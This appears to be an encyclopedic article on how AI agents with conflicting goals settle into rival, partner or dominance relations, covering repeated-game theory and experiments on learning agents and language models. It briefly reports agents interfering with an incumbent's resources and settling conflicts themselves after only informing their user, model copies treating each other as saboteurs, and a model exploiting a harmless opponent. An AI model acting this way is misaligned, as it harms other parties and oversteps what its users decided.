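# Emergent roles and stable relations among interacting AI agents with opposed goals

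## What roles and opposed goals mean for AI agents

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. In some runs, they later recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised for the damage and agreed a truce.

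When AI agents with conflicting goals meet repeatedly, they may settle into lasting relations in which each treats the other as an enemy, rival, partner, superior or subordinate. Researchers study these relations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and with ideas about people and states from sociology and international relations. They also run experiments on programs that learn by trial and error and on large language models.

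Goals can clash without anyone intending it. *ClashBench* (2026) covers agents whose task needs a resource that another party, the incumbent, is already using. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under the default condition, yet they frequently interfered with the incumbent anyway. They often told their user about the conflict but went on resolving it themselves. Having each agent serve its user faithfully does not solve the problem on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents acting for people with diverging interests inherit those people's conflict.

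### Agents, roles and relations

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, a number it receives after it acts. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for each available action. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The learner's current action can therefore depend on how another agent will respond later.

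A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools or exchanges messages over many steps. Anthropic describes such agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Some of the text the model writes runs a program or sends a message, and the result becomes input for the next step. Many also keep a stored memory. Their goals usually come from written instructions, so two of these agents have opposed goals when their instructions cannot both be fulfilled. Two reinforcement-learning agents have opposed goals when what raises one's reward lowers the other's.

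A role is a stable pattern of behaviour that one agent shows towards a particular other agent, which comes to expect it. A relation is the pair of roles that two agents hold towards each other, such as rival and rival or dominant and subordinate. In *Three cultures of anarchy*, the international-relations theorist Wendt (1999) places roles in the structure that connects actors, whereas most of his field had treated them as traits of individual actors. The same holds for AI agents, since a model can be a rival only if there is another agent to compete with. Wendt also separates the problem of getting actors to cooperate from the problem of getting stable patterns of behaviour at all, so a stable relation can be hostile.

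An enemy is another agent that one tries to harm or disable, without accepting limits on the means. A rival is another agent that one tries to outdo while accepting that it may go on competing. A partner is another agent with which one cooperates on condition that it does the same. All three words describe conduct, so an agent that locks another out of a machine treats the other as an enemy, regardless of what goes on inside the model. Game theorists also speak of partner strategies and rival strategies, which have narrower, mathematical definitions.

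Coding agents in *SCARCE*, a framework by Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), illustrate two of the three. Each agent must reconstruct a different program before a private deadline, and all need time on one shared machine. They bid credits for slots, exchange private messages and vote on the order. Two agents that bid against each other for the first slot but leave each other's work alone are rivals. Two agents became partners when they agreed to take turns for the rest of the task.

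### Where a role comes from

The simplest origin of a role or relationship is a prompt. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), one prompt makes the agent a close friend of the other player, and another makes the two colleagues on a shared project. The friendship prompt also tells the agent to maximise its own points and warns that the friend's satisfaction may come at its expense. Friendly conduct under such a prompt is weak evidence that a friendship grew out of play, because the experimenter supplied the friendship. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also separates assigned roles from emergent behaviour, covering role-based interaction and open-ended simulation in different chapters.

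An assigned role may also have little effect. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game using three versions of a prompt. One named an agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, another specified the types of team, and the third only told the agents to form teams. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were poor with all three.

A role may instead follow from the payoffs, meaning how much each possible outcome is worth to each agent. If one agent can finish on time only by taking machine time from another, the two will compete even if they have been told to be friendly. An observer who knew the payoffs could have predicted this before the agents interacted.

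An emergent role arises from the interaction itself. Kumar and colleagues use a related concept, the emergent institution. This is a norm, rule or commitment that the environment did not supply: the agents came up with it, and it stays in force after the round in which it began. In practice, the three origins mix. Payoffs often leave several arrangements open, and the history between two agents determines which one they end up in. Zhang and colleagues point out that interaction history and context shape an agent's behaviour along with the underlying model. Two copies of the same model can therefore come to hold different roles.

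### Four conditions for a stable emergent relation

A pattern between two agents counts here as a stable emergent relation if it meets four conditions:

1. Each agent directs the conduct at a particular other.
2. The pattern persists beyond the encounter in which it began.
3. It changes what the agents do.
4. No designer or prompt assigned it.

Two agents may seem to adapt to each other when each would have behaved the same way with any partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) checks for this in reference games, where partners must find wording that picks out the same object. It compares real pairs with pseudo pairs, made by matching players who had not been partners. Among human players, the ratio of shared turns rose from about 0.10 to 0.30 or more over thirty rounds in real pairs, and usually stayed near zero in pseudo pairs. Among AI agents, it stayed between 0.95 and 1.0 in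 both. The agents' wording overlapped almost completely from the start, and the particular partner had no detectable influence on it.

Measuring whether relations between agents persist requires a minimum duration and a chance baseline. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents with memories contact whomever they liked, and counted a pair as sustained after contact in seven consecutive hourly windows. By then the chance that the pair would continue into the next hour had levelled off near 0.9. Most pairs never reached this threshold, and pairs that fell silent rarely resumed. When the researchers restarted the simulation from identical conditions, some of the same pairs formed again, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would produce, though only in the main configuration.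 The agents had no goals to compete over, so the study offers a way to measure persistence but no evidence that rivalries last.

One can see whether a relation changes behaviour by looking for moments when keeping to it means giving something up. The agents in Kumar and colleagues' framework sometimes gave up a better slot to keep an earlier deal, and one of them wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". The forgone slot is better evidence than the statement, which would prove little alone because an agent that is about to lose a bid anyway can call its loss a concession.

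The same framework offers a way to check the fourth condition. Kumar and colleagues told the agents to allocate time mainly by bids. When agents instead yielded to one another because of past favours, the researchers could rule out the explanation that they were filling a gap in the instructions.

### Two games and their equilibria

In game theory, a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, where higher is better. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may still be a bad result for everyone.

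The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Silence counts as cooperation with the other robber and confession as defection. The four payoffs are usually labeled T for the temptation to defect alone, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The game requires T > R > P > S, for example 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

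| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| Confess | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

Confessing yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player confesses. Confessing, or defecting, is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual silence. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better. A single defection therefore reveals very little about a relation, because the defector would have made the same move against a stranger, an old partner or an enemy.

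In Chicken, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who swerves while the other drives on loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, here 7, 6, 2 and 0.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | R, R (6, 6) | S, T (2, 7) |
| Drive on | T, S (7, 2) | P, P (0, 0) |

With only the two lowest payoffs swapped, the best reply to an aggressive opponent is now to give way. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields. In a third, each drives on with probability 1/3, each has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.7, and they crash one time in nine. Because the game is symmetric, the payoffs don't determine which driver yields in the first two equilibria. If two identical agents meet repeatedly and the same one always yields, something in their history or circumstances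 must have determined which one it would be.

That requires a repeated game, in which the same players face the same base game repeatedly and each can make its move depend on what the other did before. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that could always continue for another round. He noted that an open-ended game is equivalent to one with a fixed chance of stopping after each round, or to one in which later payoffs count for less at a fixed rate. A reinforcement-learning agent's discount factor has the same effect, so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance that each step is the last.

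### Degrees of opposition

Hammond and colleagues sort interactions by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. Agents have identical objectives only if they win or lose together, so two agents that each want the same single prize have opposed interests. When objectives are completely opposed, the game is zero-sum, meaning that the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Games with any other fixed total are called constant-sum and can be analysed the same way. In mixed-motive games, interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real strategic interactions in this category. Similarly, when Hughes and colleagues drew the payoffs of a thousand two-player games at random, very few came close to a constant sum.

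Opposition also comes in amounts. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) sets out how any game splits in exactly one way into a common-interest part, where all players receive the same, and a zero-sum part. With two players the arithmetic is short: half the sum of their payoffs is the common part, and half the difference is the opposed part. For the row player in the two tables above, this gives:

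| Outcome | Dilemma: common | Dilemma: opposed | Chicken: common | Chicken: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Row defects alone | 2.5 | +2.5 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Row cooperates alone | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the opposed parts of the two games are the same, and the games differ only in how much the players can lose together. Against an opponent that defects, switching to defection improves the opposed part by 2.5 in either game. It lowers the common part by 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a net gain of 1, and by 4.5 in Chicken, for a net loss of 2. The size of the shared loss therefore determines whether an agent facing aggression does better by retaliating or yielding.

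If two players' payoffs have no common part, the game is strictly zero-sum, and any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Every outcome is then Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off, so there is no bargain that both would prefer to what they already have. Repeating the game doesn't change this if both players discount the future at the same rate, because their payoffs over any series of rounds still add up to zero. A promise to return a favour therefore benefits one player only as much as it harms the other.

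The players also have little need to know each other's history. By the minimax theorem, which Hughes and colleagues take as their starting point, each side in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees it a certain value on average whatever the opponent does. An agent may still study a weak opponent to exploit it, as one plays paper against somebody who always plays rock. Hostility in such a game can therefore be specific to an opponent, but there is no basis for a partnership or a truce because the two sides cannot both gain. Agents with incompatible jobs on one codebase can all benefit from a truce, because an endless fight may leave the program unusable for all of them.

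Opposed agents can also both gain by cooperating if a third party loses. In the game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, three players each choose one of two actions and divide a fixed prize. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third. If one differs, it gets nothing and the other two get half each. The game is constant-sum, but two players who agree to match each other can both raise their share from 1/3 to 1/2 at the third's expense. The loser can also be someone outside the contest. Two sellers who divide a fixed number of customers are completely opposed over market share, but if both raise their prices, both earn more because the buyers pay more.

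## Partners and rivals in repeated games

Defecting increases a player's payoff in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may reduce their total payoff in a repeated one because the other player can respond in later rounds. Biologists and game theorists call cooperation that depends on such responses direct reciprocity.

### The trigger threshold and the folk theorem

The harshest such response is the grim trigger strategy: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. Suppose both players use it, and let δ be the discount factor, or equivalently the chance that another round follows. A player that always cooperates receives R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A player that defects now receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

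R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) uses the payoffs R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1, for which the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. A defection gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, so a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to deter it. Raising T to 5, as in the earlier table, raises the threshold to 1/2. The threat is also credible because, once one player defects in every round, the other would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating.

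All this depends on the players not knowing which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in a known final round, so both players defect there. Since they will defect in that round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known.

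A repeated game with no known end has very many equilibria. The folk theorem, which circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it, describes them. According to the version in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), players in a long enough game can reach any equilibrium payoff that leaves both better off than mutual defection.

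Some of these equilibria favor one agent. Suppose A cooperates in every round and B defects in every fourth, and both know that any departure from this pattern will lead to permanent mutual defection. A averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 2.25 and B averages (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, neither gains by breaking the pattern, since even A, who does worse, would then get only about 1 per round. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as are full cooperation and permanent defection. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine whether two agents arrive at a partnership, an unequal relation in either direction, or no cooperation.

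### What partner and rival strategies guarantee

Much of the theory classifies strategies by what they guarantee against every possible opponent. Let π_A and π_B be the long-run average payoffs of players A and B. Following Murase and Baek, A's strategy is a partner strategy if it meets two conditions:

- If B uses the same strategy, π_A = π_B = R.
- If π_A < R, then π_B < R, whatever strategy B uses.

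A's strategy is a rival strategy if π_A ≥ π_B, whatever strategy B uses.

No player can earn more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against a partner strategy, so the best reply is to cooperate. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) express the same idea in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, where partner strategies never defect first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. The rival condition concerns only the difference between the two players' payoffs, so a player can satisfy it while both do badly. If an agent plays a rival strategy against everyone it meets, that strategy does not amount to a relation.

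Many well-known strategies depend only on the previous round. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) describes each as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In the table, CD means the player cooperated and the other defected. The last column assumes payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1 and players that occasionally cooperate or defect by mistake.

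| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rival |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Rival |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rival |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q | Partner if q < 2/3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Partner |
| Extortion (one example) | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 | Rival |

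Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Its generous variant forgives a defection with probability q. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3. Defecting against a generous player therefore saves 1 point now but loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q. This lowers the defector's expected total if 3(1 − q) > 1, which gives the limit q < 2/3.

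Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it averages 0.5 while the defector averages 2.5. Because it scores less than its opponent, it is not a rival strategy. The defector still gets less than the 3 it could have had from mutual cooperation. If T were 5, the defector would average exactly 3, and win-stay-lose-shift would no longer qualify as a partner strategy.

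### Extortion

A player that always defects never falls behind, but it also gets little from an opponent that responds in kind. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered rival strategies that can do better by rewarding the other player's cooperation with somewhat less than it deserves. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs, whatever the opponent does. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* writes the relation as

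π_opponent = l + s(π_self − l),

where l is a baseline payoff and s is the slope. An extortionate strategy sets l = P and s below 1. With s = 1/2, the opponent's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is always half the extortioner's. The extortion factor χ is the inverse of the slope, so here χ = 2. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes χ as the amount by which the extortioner's long-term payoff rises when the other's rises by one. At χ = 1 the two always gain equally, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies that case with tit-for-tat.

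For s = 1/2 and payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, Murase and Baek's general formula gives the example in the table. The extortioner never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates. Against a constant cooperator, the extortioner averages (5/7) × 3 + (2/7) × 4 ≈ 3.29 and the cooperator averages (5/7) × 3 ≈ 2.14. Their gains above P are 2.29 and 1.14, consistent with the relation. The cooperator could punish the extortioner by defecting, but both would then lose their gains. A cooperator that cares only about its own payoff does best by accepting the unequal split.

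People can learn to accept such a split. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the game was long enough and the people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortioners earned an average payoff above that for mutual cooperation.

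Extortion works badly between extortioners. If each enforces the relation with s = 1/2 on the other, both relations can hold only when each player receives 1, the payoff from mutual defection. An extortioner therefore needs a compliant opponent, and is less likely to meet one as extortion spreads.

### One mistake between two reciprocators

If nobody ever made a mistake, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would count as both partner and rival strategies. Mistakes separate the two classes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and B defects by accident. In the next round, A retaliates while B, copying A's earlier move, cooperates. B then retaliates, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each alternately receives 4 and 0, so their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

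A second mistake is as likely to turn the alternation into mutual defection as it is to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare and equally likely for both players, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average is again 2, however rare the mistakes are, because the pair can return to cooperation only through further mistakes. Grim trigger does worse. Baek and colleagues note that one accidental defection sets off indefinite defection, which lowers the average to 1 unless a later accident undoes it.

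Win-stay-lose-shift recovers quickly from an accidental defection. After B defects by accident, A has the worst payoff and switches to defection, while B has the best and defects again. Both then get 1, so both switch and cooperation resumes. The weakness is that a player using this strategy also returns to cooperation after mutual defection with somebody who defects on purpose.

For Murase and Baek, the central difficulty is that a player must forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival. The player sees only the move, not the intention behind it.

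Their solution, CAPRI, uses a longer memory to tell the two cases apart. Its name comes from its five rules, which refer to the last three rounds:

1. Cooperate if both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment. After defecting by mistake, cooperate while the other player retaliates.
3. Punish an opponent that broke mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again if it accepts the punishment.
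4. Recover. If either player cooperates during mutual defection, return to cooperation.
5. In every other case, defect.

The difference from tit-for-tat appears two rounds after the accident:

| Round | Tit-for-tat: A, B | Payoffs | CAPRI: A, B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's mistake | C, D | 0, 4 | C, D | 0, 4 |
| One round later | D, C | 4, 0 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| Two rounds later | C, D | 0, 4 | C, C | 3, 3 |
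| Three rounds later | D, C | 4, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |

Because of the accident, each CAPRI player receives 4 points instead of 6 over the two disturbed rounds, but loses nothing after that. The two tit-for-tat players keep losing an average of 1 point each per round.

Recovery cannot be faster, since a rival strategy has to retaliate at least once. Recovery also requires three rounds of memory. With only two, the moves that repair a mistake would let an opponent keep exploiting a CAPRI player by repeating a certain sequence. The fifth rule protects against an opponent that keeps defecting when it should accept punishment. In this respect CAPRI resembles grim trigger, except that CAPRI can return to cooperation.

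Murase and Baek counted the strategies that are both partner and rival, which they call friendly rivals, and found them extremely rare among deterministic strategies. A deterministic strategy prescribes a definite move for every history. With m rounds of memory there are 4^m possible histories, so there are 2^(4^m) such strategies.

| Rounds of memory | Possible strategies | Both partner and rival |
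|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 7,018,265,885,034 |

The seven trillion strategies are only about one in 2.6 million of those with three rounds of memory, so two agents trying strategies at random would be unlikely to find one of them. A designer could write CAPRI's rules into an agent, but the resulting behaviour would then be assigned rather than emergent.

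### When evolution favours partners or rivals

In evolutionary models of these games, players in a population tend to copy those that earn more, and random mutation introduces new strategies. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, found that partner strategies prevail when the population and the benefit of cooperation are both large. If either is small, rival strategies have the advantage.

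Population size matters because copying depends on relative success. In a population of two, harming the other player improves a player's standing as much as gaining the same amount would. In a population of thousands, harming one opponent barely changes the average, and players that earn 3 from each other do better than those that earn 1.

Cooperation in these models often collapses and returns. In a simulation by Baek and colleagues with 100 players and a 1% error rate, tit-for-tat displaced constant defectors, constant cooperators displaced tit-for-tat, and defectors then exploited the cooperators. Defectors could return because constant cooperators, unlike tit-for-tat players, did not retaliate.

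Friendly rivals resist replacement in populations of any size. In 2020, Murase and Baek ran simulations that regularly introduced CAPRI into a population, where it overwhelmed the other strategies under a wide range of conditions. In 2023, they let mutation search among strategies with up to three rounds of memory. Friendly rivals played only a minor role when anyone in the population could meet anyone else, because an ordinary partner or rival strategy was usually good enough. They became dominant when the population was divided into groups whose members played one another and occasionally imitated outsiders. Players had to be strict to survive within their group, but cooperative groups did better than uncooperative ones. Cooperation came close to its maximum even when its benefit was too low to sustain it in an undivided population.

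Nowak's 2026 simulations show that a large, varied population can sustain cooperation without any group structure. With 100 players and few mutations, many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma remained stuck at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, nearly all versions reached the maximum payoff. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 stayed highly cooperative even when helpers gave up 99.7% as much as recipients gained. At 100%, the game would be zero-sum. Cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift towards excessive leniency. Nowak attributes the sustained cooperation to the variety of strategies in a large population, which slows this drift.

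The finding depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak's mutations favoured cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the process was much less effective when these probabilities were drawn uniformly. Players who remembered only one round also struggled in many games with payoffs ordered as in Chicken.

No strategy is best against every set of opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments among 195 strategies and found none that performed well across all settings. Whether an agent benefits from being a partner or a rival therefore depends partly on the agents it meets.

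### Which strategies language models follow

Researchers have to infer a language model's strategy from its play, because the model did not evolve in such a population and its developers rarely choose a strategy for it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten cooperation games, four of which were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected.

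| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | None of the three |

The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is weaker than it sounds. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect right after the opponent defects. They differ in how they respond when the opponent returns to cooperation, and these two rates do not measure that response separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a more informative case, in which GPT-4 permanently switched to defection after the other player defected once, even if that player later cooperated.

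Affonso told the models in the prompt that there would be ten rounds, so their final moves can show whether they cooperate only while an opponent can still retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Its cooperation evidently did not depend entirely on the threat of retaliation. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it fails to reason backwards from the last round. Affonso also ran only one trial of the strongest models for each combination of game and opponent.

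A model may also exploit an opponent it has identified as harmless. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the researchers estimated after each sentence of reasoning how likely the model was to believe this about its opponent, and how likely it was to defect. Once the belief had settled, the probability of defection rose sharply. The evolutionary simulations also show that unconditional cooperators are vulnerable to exploitation.

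Models often announce a reciprocal strategy when they can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) examined what people and AI players said in two versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The AI players stated tit-for-tat in about 51% of observations in each version, while the people playing with them stated it in fewer than 4% in both versions. The AI players stated grim trigger in 17.2% of observations in one version and 1.6% in the other.

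LLM agents' play often fits no textbook strategy. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, collected 200,000 decisions from five commercial models, each playing against itself. They compared every ten-round sequence with always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Most sequences matched none of the four exactly. A classifier assigned the closest label, and 94.6% of the sequences it labelled tit-for-tat had no exact match. A model's next move also generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Both findings are reasons for caution about calling such play reciprocal.

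An earlier study by an overlapping team shows how unreliable these labels can be. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report win-stay-lose-shift as the most common strategy of Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%, but write in their conclusion that the same model often defaults to always defecting. The results and the appendix also differ on whether Arabic or English prompts produce the most defection.

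### Payoff size, wording and model family

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game strategically unchanged. Han and colleagues used multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, and all five models they tested changed their behaviour. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27.4% and 91.0% of the time depending on the multiplier, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37.1% and 45.2%. The models often moved in opposite directions, so an average across them doesn't describe any single model. The prompt language that produced the most cooperation also differed between models.

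Telling a model to be selfish or cooperative did not reliably make it act that way. When no number in the game exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the instruction "You are selfish" than under "You are cooperative". Qwen3 and Grok did so at every payoff size. The payoffs were penalties, and the researchers verified the scoring but not whether the models understood the game. Misreading the penalties could therefore explain part of this result.

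Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the assigned character the same and changed only the format in which the prompt presented it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain format and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the game's framing or how its history was presented usually had less effect.

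Models from the same developer do not always cooperate at similar rates. In Affonso's study, the four strongest Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive generations. An agent may therefore stop being a dependable partner after a routine upgrade, even if its instructions and opponent stay the same.

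Interaction can magnify these differences. Changing the wording from plain to descriptive shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed opponents and by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. The shift was also larger between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mutual retaliation would explain the increase: if the wording makes one copy defect early, the other may respond in kind, as in the tit-for-tat example. The hostility then develops through play, but a different description of the same character could have prevented it. To separate the effect of the agents' shared history from that of the prompt, researchers need to repeat the game with equivalent wordings.

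## How equal agents come to dominate or yield

Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can treat each other alike and both do well. In some versions of Chicken, equal treatment works poorly, and two identical agents do best when one regularly presses its claim and the other yields. This is a dominance relationship, and it can form even if neither is stronger or more capable.

### The cost of equal roles

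In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) gave learning agents payoffs that show this loss. In their version of Chicken, driving on is "hawk" and swerving is "dove", with R = 0, S = −2, T = 5 and P = −10.

| Chicken | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

A hawk and a dove together earn 3 points, while two doves earn 0. An unequal pair earns more than two doves only if T + S is greater than 2R. With the earlier payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, two drivers who both swerved earned 12 between them, while an unequal pair earned only 9.

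Suppose that nothing tells the agents apart, and each plays dove with the same probability p. Against such an opponent, dove earns −2(1 − p) on average and hawk earns 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10. At the mixed equilibrium both actions must earn the same, so

−2 + 2p = 15p − 10, which gives p = 8/13.

Each agent then plays hawk 38% of the time and earns −10/13, or about −0.77. Both play hawk in roughly 15% of their meetings, and they lose more in these clashes than they gain in all their other meetings. If the two could commit to a shared probability q of playing hawk, each would average 3q − 13q². This is highest at q = 3/26, where each would still earn only about 0.17.

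| Arrangement | First agent | Second agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Both always dove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shared probability | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fixed roles | 5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Taking turns | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The subordinate does worse under fixed roles than in any other row. It yields anyway because, against an opponent that always plays hawk, it gets −2 by yielding and −10 by resisting. Resisting loses it 8 points per round, and swapping roles would gain it 7, so ten rounds of resistance would leave it better off only if the other agent then yielded for at least twelve. An agent that plans far ahead might risk this, but one that adjusts its behaviour to its immediate rewards will learn to yield.

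### What decides who yields

The mixed equilibrium is unstable when agents learn from each other's behaviour. Playing hawk earns 13p − 8 points more than playing dove against an opponent that plays dove with probability p. If agent A happens to play hawk 45% of the time (p = 0.55), hawk earns B 0.85 points less per round than dove, so B learns to yield more often. Once B plays dove 70% of the time, hawk earns A 1.1 points more than dove, and A becomes more aggressive. A small initial difference, such as random starting weights or a few lucky rounds, can grow until one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, a process game theorists call symmetry breaking.

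Two agents trained to avoid collisions went through a similar process in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025). Each had to reach the opposite side of a symmetrical layout, and a collision ended the episode with a large penalty. One learned to go straight and the other to step out of its way, rather than both making equal detours. Neither could then earn more reward by changing only its own route.

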